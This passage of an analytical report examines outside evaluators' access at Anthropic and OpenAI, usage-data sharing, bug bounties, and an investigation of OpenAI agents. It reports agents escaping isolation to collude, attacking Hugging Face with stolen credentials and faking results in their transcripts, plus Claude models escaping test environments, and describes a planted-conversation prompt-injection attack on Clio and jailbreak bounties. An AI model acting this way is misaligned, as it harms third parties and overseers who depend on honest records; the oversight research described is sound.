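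The agreement also limits when Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo can publish an employee's claim if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer says that one training run rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo might be able to establish this from the training records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

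There is a decent argument for checking what employees say, because they can be wrong about their own company, as METR found at Anthropic in 2025. But attestation gives OpenAI the most power over claims about events nobody wrote down. If managers cancelled a worrying test in a meeting and nobody took notes, only OpenAI could confirm it. If OpenAI refused, readers would know only that it had refused to confirm something, and might suspect the worst, as Grossman's buyers would.

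OpenAI has less power over Apollo's other findings than some press coverage suggests. Mother Jones complained that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation, which is fair regarding scope and interviews. According to Apollo, the agreement lets OpenAI ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

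### Altman's pledge and METR's proposals

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms were much narrower and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. This limits what they can learn about known weaknesses, because engineers often mention strange results to each other long before anyone puts them in a report, and many are never reported.

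thezvi has another objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had named this as one of the main uses of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he also thought the collaborations reasonable and worth having as a first step.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, since an unreleased model and its training records are very sensitive. But an assessor with an agreed scope has to ask before following a question from one system to the next, which an employee can usually do freely. OpenAI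 is right about the lack of standards, although that doesn't explain why it gave less access than its chief executive had promised.

METR had published its own proposals in October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

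| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors | METR's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | METR chooses its methods and criteria | The two sides agree a scope first; METR sets priorities within one training run | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour |
| **Systems** | Close to those of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment | Code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's |
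| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo interviews approved employees and can ask for others | Private interviews |
| **Publication** | No veto | Apollo needs attestation or its own evidence for what staff say; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Prompt publication |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Apollo can explain how cuts to confidential information affect its conclusions | Openness about redactions and limits on access |

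Anthropic's terms come closer than OpenAI's to what METR wanted. They may still fall short on interviews, because employees who are encouraged to talk may not be allowed to do so in private. The two companies differ less on redactions than the criticism of OpenAI might suggest. They differ more in how freely evaluators can look around and whom they can question. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

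### The argument over publication

The companies publicly promised evaluators more freedom than they first sought to give them in negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

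The people said that the companies feared losing trade secrets, particularly if evaluators took them to rivals. Under one measure being discussed, company employees would have watched the evaluators work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that the information the companies consider most valuable can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

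Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it usually redacted confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

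These replies are partly compatible with what the sources said. A company could ask for a broad right to remove confidential material and honestly deny that it wanted to approve the whole text. The evaluator might see little difference if the company also decided what counted as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that lets a company block the publication of confidential information. Such clauses are common in business, but they can restrict what an evaluator includes in its main product, a public report.

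By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. It announced METR's terms a week later.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made people more suspicious of its terms by dismissing three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

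The researchers say the November terms are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

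OpenAI and the researchers could both be right, OpenAI about the dismissals and the researchers about the terms. A company has to be able to discipline someone who hands over material without permission, or its agreements with evaluators would mean very little. But employees who don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong will probably be more careful than the rules require. An approved engineer who isn't sure whether she may mention an old fault to Apollo now has a strong reason to keep quiet. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this effect and make any later dismissal easier to judge.

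### What the timing suggests

Both companies opened up to outside evaluators after security incidents involving their models came to light that summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Amodei and Altman made their promises in September, and both companies signed the White House accord at the end of the month. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry by then. Anthropic let METR in by mid-October, and OpenAI signed its agreements in November, around the time California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

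Weak incentives to share would explain this sequence, since companies should then share more after a scandal. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Both companies probably would not have made the same promise within days of each other in a year without a scandal.

The protections the companies sought are also consistent with a fear of rivals. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would have done far more to protect trade secrets than to stop hackers. The early demands for control over publication could reflect the same fear, or a fear of embarrassment. A company worried only about attackers should let evaluators publish everything except dangerous details. If Reuters' sources are right, neither company would agree to that in early October. Anthropic later came close to accepting it for METR, though it can also redact commercial secrets.

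Fear of attackers explains less of this, but it hasn't gone away. At the end of August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access about six weeks later. A company preoccupied with hackers might have waited longer, but METR's team works on Anthropic's own hardware, a precaution that would reassure such a company.

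The timing isn't enough to establish the companies' motive, partly because the incidents also gave them new information. OpenAI may have realised in July that its agents were more dangerous than it had thought and that its own staff were missing problems. It would then want outside help even if no customer, journalist or senator had noticed. In the earlier worked example, if the developer learned that the flaw would do twice as much harm as it had thought, its benefit from sharing its list would rise from 4 to 8, above its cost of 5.4, so it would share. Public anger that made the developer bear more of the harm could lead to the same change of policy, and an outsider couldn't tell from the change alone which had caused it.

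Some of the access came before the summer. METR questioned Anthropic's staff in 2025. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI also let outsiders test their internal monitoring in short exercises during 2026. Embedding may have been the next step in a process already under way, and the incidents may only have sped it up. Anthropic's tiers fit this explanation, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before reaching the top tier.

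Public pressure also doesn't easily explain why the two companies ended up with such different terms. OpenAI had the more notorious incident and faced a state lawsuit, yet it gave its assessors less freedom. Perhaps it had more to lose from what they might find, or perhaps it had less experience working with METR in this way. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations reliably. Transluce's second assessment, due in early 2027, may offer better evidence. If OpenAI provides the promised access after public attention has moved on, pressure will seem a weaker explanation than it did in November.

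## Sharing past conversations and agent logs

Testers can write thousands of prompts, but they can't predict everything that millions of customers will type. Even the METR team working inside Anthropic can't read customers' conversations.

### What old records can show

If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A company with a million conversations on file probably has about ten examples, though it still has to find them.

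Records can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to sort conversations into groups without staff having to read them. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse may not show up in any single conversation, so a tester who asked Claude for one marketing article wouldn't have discovered the network. Anthropic also used Clio to find places where its safety classifiers blocked harmless conversations or missed harmful ones. A tester can look for such mistakes herself, but she can't tell which are common without knowing what people usually ask.

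Some faults may appear only late in a long conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, used conversations that users had donated. Those with the chatbot Replika averaged 564 turns, and few testers would keep a conversation going for that long.

Old records mainly help a tester decide where to start. They can't replace fresh testing, because they show only what users happened to try, often with an older model. A tester who finds a strange answer in the records still has to vary the question to learn what caused it.

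### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its customers' conversations through Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The groups, all of which Anthropic already knew and trusted, were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR.

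Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each group of researchers wrote a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, then tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. The researchers could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed them.

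Claude then read about 250,000 conversations for each study, all from April and May 2026. Software grouped similar answers into clusters and dropped those with too few conversations or accounts. Claude wrote a short description of each remaining cluster, and Anthropic's staff checked every description. The researchers received the descriptions and the number of conversations in each category, but never saw the conversations.

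Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic left out business customers, so the pilot couldn't show how Claude behaves when a company such as a bank builds it into its own software.

None of the groups was looking for weaknesses. Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. The Stanford group used 17 questions to study how people work with Claude, according to *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). The group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affected others or was hard to undo. Four of the questions dealt with friction between the user and Claude, the closest the pilot came to looking for faults. But much of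 this friction was productive, for example when a user saw a first attempt and realised that the request had been unclear.

The pilot is therefore useful evidence about whether a company can share records safely, but it provides little evidence about how much the records would help a tester. Tamkin and colleagues' examples are more relevant to that question, although Anthropic's own staff found those problems.

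### What Anthropic could change or remove

Anthropic's contracts with the groups let it review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could otherwise publish freely, including results that made Anthropic look bad. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its tool. A company could use an accuracy review to object to conclusions it dislikes, but Anthropic also published the same categories and counts the researchers received, so anyone can check the conclusions against them.

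Before sharing the results, Anthropic removed or edited clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. These clusters covered 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic shared most clusters that showed only what rule-breaking users were trying to do, such as get advice on a prohibited activity. It also told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

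The Stanford paper *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* describes the cuts differently, stating that Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies. A reader might conclude that the data contained no misuse, but by Anthropic's account most of the misuse remained.

If Anthropic's account is right, concern about attackers explains its choices better than concern about its reputation does. It released the number of customers asking for prohibited things, which a company worried mainly about its reputation would have wanted to hide. It withheld the methods, which are more useful to an attacker. The methods are also embarrassing, so concern about reputation may still have played a part.

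It is less clear how much protection the cuts provided. A method formed a cluster only if a minimum number of accounts had used it, so several people must already have known it. Many more might still have learned it from a published description, as happened with the ring attack in Go.

The cuts probably made little difference to a study of productivity, but the missing 3 or 4% may have been the most valuable part for someone looking for weaknesses. Anthropic passes data on rule-breaking to its own Safeguards team, and it could presumably show the same clusters to a few vetted testers without publishing them.

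### Errors and delays

Claude's answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. In Anthropic's example, if researchers ask about each user's attitude to running, Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Similarly, if they ask what Claude did wrong, it will find something wrong in nearly every conversation unless they let it answer "nothing notable".

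The descriptions of clusters can make this worse. Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude already tends to assume the worst, so it might call ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". When Anthropic first checked the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but that check covered only conversation topics. Nobody had validated Claude's judgements of how a model behaved or how a user felt, and Anthropic warns researchers not to use the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs.

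This seriously limits testers, whose questions would mostly be about the model's behaviour. Suppose a cluster is described as Claude encouraging users to stop taking medicine. Without the conversations, a tester can't tell whether Claude gave dangerous advice or correctly explained a doctor's instructions. She could try to reproduce the behaviour from her own account, but if she failed, she wouldn't know whether the fault was rare or had never existed.

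The trial on WildChat caught only some of the bad questions, because WildChat users do more casual and creative writing than Claude users do. Several questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic's own researchers deal with such problems by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review after each revision.

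The work was also slow. Anthropic began the partnerships in February and published the first results in August, when Oxford and METR were still writing theirs up. Anthropic, which paid for all the runs, called the pilot resource-intensive and slow by the standards of an AI lab. Delay matters more in a search for weaknesses than in a study of how people feel about chatbots, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the tester gets the results.

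### Whether anyone could identify the users

Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results before it published them. They had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits with an offer of more, and a document describing the harms Anthropic wanted to prevent. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. This didn't expose anyone, but Anthropic plans to require many more users per cluster.

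Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit didn't rule out an attack they had developed. Suppose the tool drops every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, and an attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker submits 49 near-identical conversations that mention these details. If the tool groups the victim's conversation with them, the cluster reaches 50 and is kept. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that get the model to include the victim's illness in the cluster's description.

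They tested this on their own copy of Clio, mixing invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases, and when it named an illness it was almost always right. Another model, asked to check the descriptions for private information, missed major leaks.

Anthropic had considered planted conversations and thought the attack too difficult to be worthwhile. It reasoned that an outsider wouldn't know what the researchers would ask or which weeks Anthropic would sample, and that most planted conversations wouldn't be in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers taking part, or people they know, could have this information. They agree that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations, but point to claims that malicious actors already do this routinely.

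Random sampling is probably a better defence than they suggest. The attacker can plant more conversations, but he can't make Anthropic pick the victim's. If Anthropic samples one conversation in a hundred, he will usually fail because the victim's isn't in the sample. Still, the audit couldn't have tested for this attack, because the Imperial team saw only finished clusters and the attack begins before the sampling. Anthropic could prevent insiders from planting conversations by sampling only those that took place before it told the researchers about the study.

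### Six days with OpenAI's agent logs

Outside testers got much closer to the original records after the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

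METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a Redwood researcher received for a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices into what the agents had done and why. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. The logs were therefore nearly the only evidence of how it had behaved, and new tests couldn't have replaced them.

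OpenAI planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first provided part of the agents' message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board. Many entries were fragments of files, and the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. But the full set of entries arrived late on the last day, so the investigators had hardly any time to study it.

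OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators wanted to know how much this search had missed. On a second visit in early August, they took 15 messages about the attack from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They succeeded for only three messages. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

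For a third visit in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler search that the investigators could check, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts. They already had some of these, so the total rose to about 1,300. Of 100 random messages from the board, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

Outside testers can rarely measure how much a company has left out. The investigators could in this case because they had two sets of records of the same events and compared them. Other testers could use the same method, for instance by asking for the list of alerts from a company's monitoring system and checking whether the transcripts they received include the conversations that triggered those alerts.

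With the extra records and time, the testers also discovered on their third visit that agents had faked the results of some of their own commands, which made parts of the transcripts false. They found this in about 7% of transcripts. All the cases they saw were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### Letting AI agents read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the three investigators couldn't have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read much of it, including most of the results of a search for large joint projects among the attacking agents.

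The agents' analysis was often poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the agent summarising this didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive.

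About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model to read the logs would have been safer, but OpenAI would then have had to send its logs to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own computers.

Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and quoted Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators acknowledged this in their report. They thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that without AI they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had. A huge archive may therefore not help a tester much unless she also has computing power,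 time and a reliable way to search it. In this case, OpenAI sharply raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use its model, and nine of its researchers answered their questions.

### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had said before the investigation that a full inquiry would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

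OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted it in the text. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access America's transport safety board gets after a plane crash.

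METR repeatedly gives intellectual property as the reason for OpenAI's cuts to the report. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, how large the agents' budgets were, and how METR had estimated the length of certain interruptions. These details might help a competitor but would be of little use to a hacker. OpenAI also let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts full of hacking techniques. It seems to have trusted them with dangerous information and worried more about what its rivals would learn from the published report.

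### Public collections of conversations

Researchers who can't get a company's records can use public ones, such as WildChat, the largest public collection of its kind. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offered free chatbots on Hugging Face to people who agreed to let it publish their conversations. They had to agree twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The first release contains just over a million conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later one includes conversations up to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that each conversation comes with details such as the date, the model and the user's country.

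Unlike Anthropic's three partners, anyone who studies WildChat can read the conversations and check a surprising result. But the people who used the chatbots probably know more about technology than most, since they found them on a site for AI developers. They also knew the institute would publish what they wrote. Someone who wants to talk about suicide or a confidential contract would probably go elsewhere, so WildChat is likely to miss some of the conversations in which a fault would do the most harm.

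Researchers have used WildChat to look for faults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined a random sample of 100,000 English conversations, after leaving out those that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The study therefore concerns failures in ordinary use. A red teamer might begin with the conversations it left out, which include jailbreak attempts and requests for sexual content.

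LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations from websites where people could try and compare chatbots. Its creators used some of the jailbreaks in it to build a safety test. People comparing chatbots may give them puzzles or try to trip them up more often than ordinary customers do, which helps testers find faults but makes it hard to estimate how common those faults are in ordinary use.

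A newer project, the AI Observatory, combines seven collections of conversations that researchers gathered with users' consent, and covers 52 models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok. Anka Reuel, who co-leads it, complained to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source can confirm what companies report about how people use their products. The Observatory's 24,521 conversations average about three and a half exchanges each, so they are of little use for studying faults that develop slowly.

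Donated conversations can fill some of that gap, as in the audit of companion chatbots. The researchers obtained 553 conversations without the companies' help and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. Users chose which conversations to donate, and the transcripts didn't include the settings that shaped each chatbot's personality. A tester could see that a chatbot had responded badly but not whether the company or the user had set it up that way.

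Anthropic's release is different because all of it came from people trying to make models misbehave. In 2022 it published about 40,000 attacks by recruited participants, who also rated how well each attack had worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that participants had more success getting misinformation than help with digital piracy, and that models using this kind of data were generally harder to attack. Other developers can therefore use the collection to find and repair faults in their own models. But the attacks are on models from 2022, when Anthropic had not yet launched a public chatbot, so the release revealed little that anyone could use against its customers.

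### Records that contain no user data

Privacy is a strong reason not to let outsiders read customers' conversations, and would be even if there were no attackers and the company were eager to help. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names may not hide who they are if a conversation describes a small town and an unusual job. A tester's promise of secrecy doesn't fully solve this, because the customer agreed to talk to a chatbot, not to the tester.

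Privacy is a reason to withhold only those records that contain somebody's private information. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish it from competitive pressure, which they say discourages companies from releasing usage data even when doing so would be in the public interest. A company that refuses to share a record with no customers in it must have another reason, which could be any of the other four in the earlier example of the academic's request.

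Many of the records most useful to testers don't involve customers. A company's automated tests usually consist of one model prompting another. In internal red teaming, the "user" is an employee or contractor, whose contract can allow the company to share the transcripts. Anthropic published such material in 2022. A list of faults and the dates engineers fixed them needn't mention anyone. Logs of agents in training or in test environments generally don't involve customers either, which is one reason OpenAI could show so many to METR.

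Developers need to remove private information from some of these records before sharing them. Tests may include prompts copied from real customers, and logs of employees using agents at work may contain private messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and tried to get into private files, so their logs could contain other people's secrets. Removing passwords and replacing real prompts with invented ones takes engineering work, but it is much easier than disguising a long conversation about someone's divorce.

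A company could ask customers for permission to share their conversations with outside testers. WildChat shows that some people will let strangers read what they write, at least in return for a free chatbot. The company would have to ask for this separately, because permission to use conversations for improving models, which Anthropic had from the Claude Code users in METR's study, isn't the same as permission to show them to an outside tester. It could ask when a customer reports a bad answer, since the customer has already chosen to show that conversation to someone. The tester would then see only faults that customers noticed, but could read the whole exchange and check what had gone wrong.

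## Bug bounties and prize contests

Companies that run bug bounties publish which products testers may examine, which kinds of fault they will pay for, and how much they will pay. Bounty hunters use this information to decide where to look, but they rarely learn which faults the company has already found.

### From scope to payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's bounty program, one of the largest. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on the type of flaw and how much harm it could do in the affected product. Google's engineers judge how serious each reported flaw is and how good the report is. They pass real problems to the product teams and merge reports with the same cause. Reviewers then set the payment, and may reduce it if, for example, the attack works only in limited conditions. Most reports lead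 to no bug. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties for other firms. An older version of OpenAI's rules, from when the top reward was $20,000, required testers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI promised credit only to the first person to report a flaw, and only if the report led to a change in its code or settings. It also promised legal protection to testers who followed the rules.

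Bug hunters can infer a company's priorities from its rewards. A company that pays far more for a way into customers' accounts than for a leaked error message is more worried about account break-ins. Reward amounts are much less useful than a list of weaknesses, but they take almost no effort to share and give attackers little information they couldn't guess.

### Faults the company already knows about

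Bounties generally don't pay for duplicates. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* defines a duplicate as a report of an issue that was "previously known or identified", which can include flaws found by the company's own staff. Google closes a report if it had already found the flaw internally and was working on it. Intigriti, another bounty platform, also lets companies reject reports of flaws they knew about. It suggests that companies give its triage team, which sorts incoming reports, a list of known vulnerabilities. A company may therefore already have written the list that hunters need to avoid duplicates.

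The rule makes sense for the company, which gains little by paying twice for the same flaw. But hunters don't have the list, so they may work on a flaw that is already on it. An older Google page, *Duplicates*, acknowledges that a hunter can lose hours, days or weeks of work because someone else reported the flaw first, in one case by seconds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $5,000 for a certain kind of flaw but nothing for flaws it already knows about, which make up 40% of those a hunter would find. If each flaw takes her 50 hours to find, she earns $60 an hour on average instead of $100. The company would have to raise the reward to about $8,300 to make up the difference, and she would still spend 40% of her time on flaws it already knew about.

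A bug hunter also has to trust the company when it says it already knew about a flaw. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* makes this a little easier to check by requiring a company that calls a report a duplicate of something in its own records to supply evidence for comparison. Bugcrowd also tells companies to pay for any eligible report that causes them to make a change. On that principle, a company that ignored a flaw for a year and fixed it only because a hunter reported it would arguably owe her the reward.

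Companies can also tell hunters about known flaws in advance. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* describes an option, off by default, to show how many known issues each product has, sorted by type. Bugcrowd says this reduces duplicates and attracts more hunters, because they have a better chance of being first to find something. This is plausible, but Bugcrowd gives no figures and benefits from busy programmes.

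These counts resemble the list of weakness types that Charnock and colleagues would disclose at a minimum. An attacker who sees that a payment page has four unresolved access-control flaws knows where to start but still has to find them. Bugcrowd's software compiles the counts, so the work involved is a weak reason to withhold them. A company that leaves the box unticked may be afraid of attackers, may not want to show how many flaws it hasn't fixed, or may not have looked at the settings.

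Duplicates are harder to identify when the fault is in an AI model. Bugcrowd and Intigriti ask whether one fix would resolve two reports. Engineers can usually answer this for a website by looking at the code. But if hunters submit ten wordings of a jailbreak, retraining the model might stop all ten or only six, and nobody can be sure beforehand. In Go, defences against one version of the ring attack kept failing against others. Bugcrowd also considers it only a partial fix to filter out an attack without changing the underlying code. A chatbot's safety classifier is such a filter, and sometimes it is the only fix available.

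OpenAI gave much the same reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its security bounty. It wrote in the bounty's rules that problems with model safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed people who found such problems to a feedback form and offered no payment for the reports.

### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI has since added two programmes that cover some of what the security bounty leaves out.

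| | Security bounty | Safety bounty | Biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays for** | Security flaws in OpenAI's products and systems | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways round account bans | A single prompt that defeats the safeguards on a set of biology questions |
| **Top payment** | About $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| **Open to** | The public | The public | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |

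OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, according to its launch announcement. ITPro reported in *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* that OpenAI later raised the maximum to $100,000.

In November 2026 OpenAI increased the rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in OpenAI's main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

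The largest figure, $171,925, is a $100,000 reward increased by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that OpenAI multiplies the $100,000 by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is very good. A hunter in the highest loyalty tier gets a further bonus, which must be another 15% to reach OpenAI's total. OpenAI gives that total as an illustration and hasn't said that anyone has earned it. Punto Informatico also reports that the security firm Parameter Labs had received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

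OpenAI (2026) launched the safety bounty on 25 March, mainly for attacks on agents. For example, a bounty hunter might hide instructions in a web page that make someone else's agent send her that person's private data. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would only just have qualified.

This rule saves reviewers from investigating faults they can't reproduce, but it also discourages hunters from pursuing faults that appear less often. An attack that works once in 20 attempts would earn nothing, although a criminal who tried it on 10,000 people could expect about 500 victims. Results near the limit also depend partly on luck. If an attack works half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, it has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

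Hunters also have to propose a fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes rules that require a fault to be fixable through a clear set of steps, and OpenAI won't pay for suggestions that would only improve the product. SecurityWeek's Arghire reports that rewards reach $7,500 and are at OpenAI's discretion. A hunter who can't see how an agent is built may find it harder to propose a fix than to show that a fault exists.

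It is less clear whether the safety bounty excludes known issues. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) says the bounty excludes anything "already widely known". OpenAI's announcement describes a narrower exclusion, for jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. If the broader rule applies, hunters can at least look up what is widely known, which they can't do with a fault that only OpenAI has recorded.

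OpenAI left other jailbreaks out of the safety bounty too, and it handles some of the most dangerous ones privately. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology questions. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off moderation.

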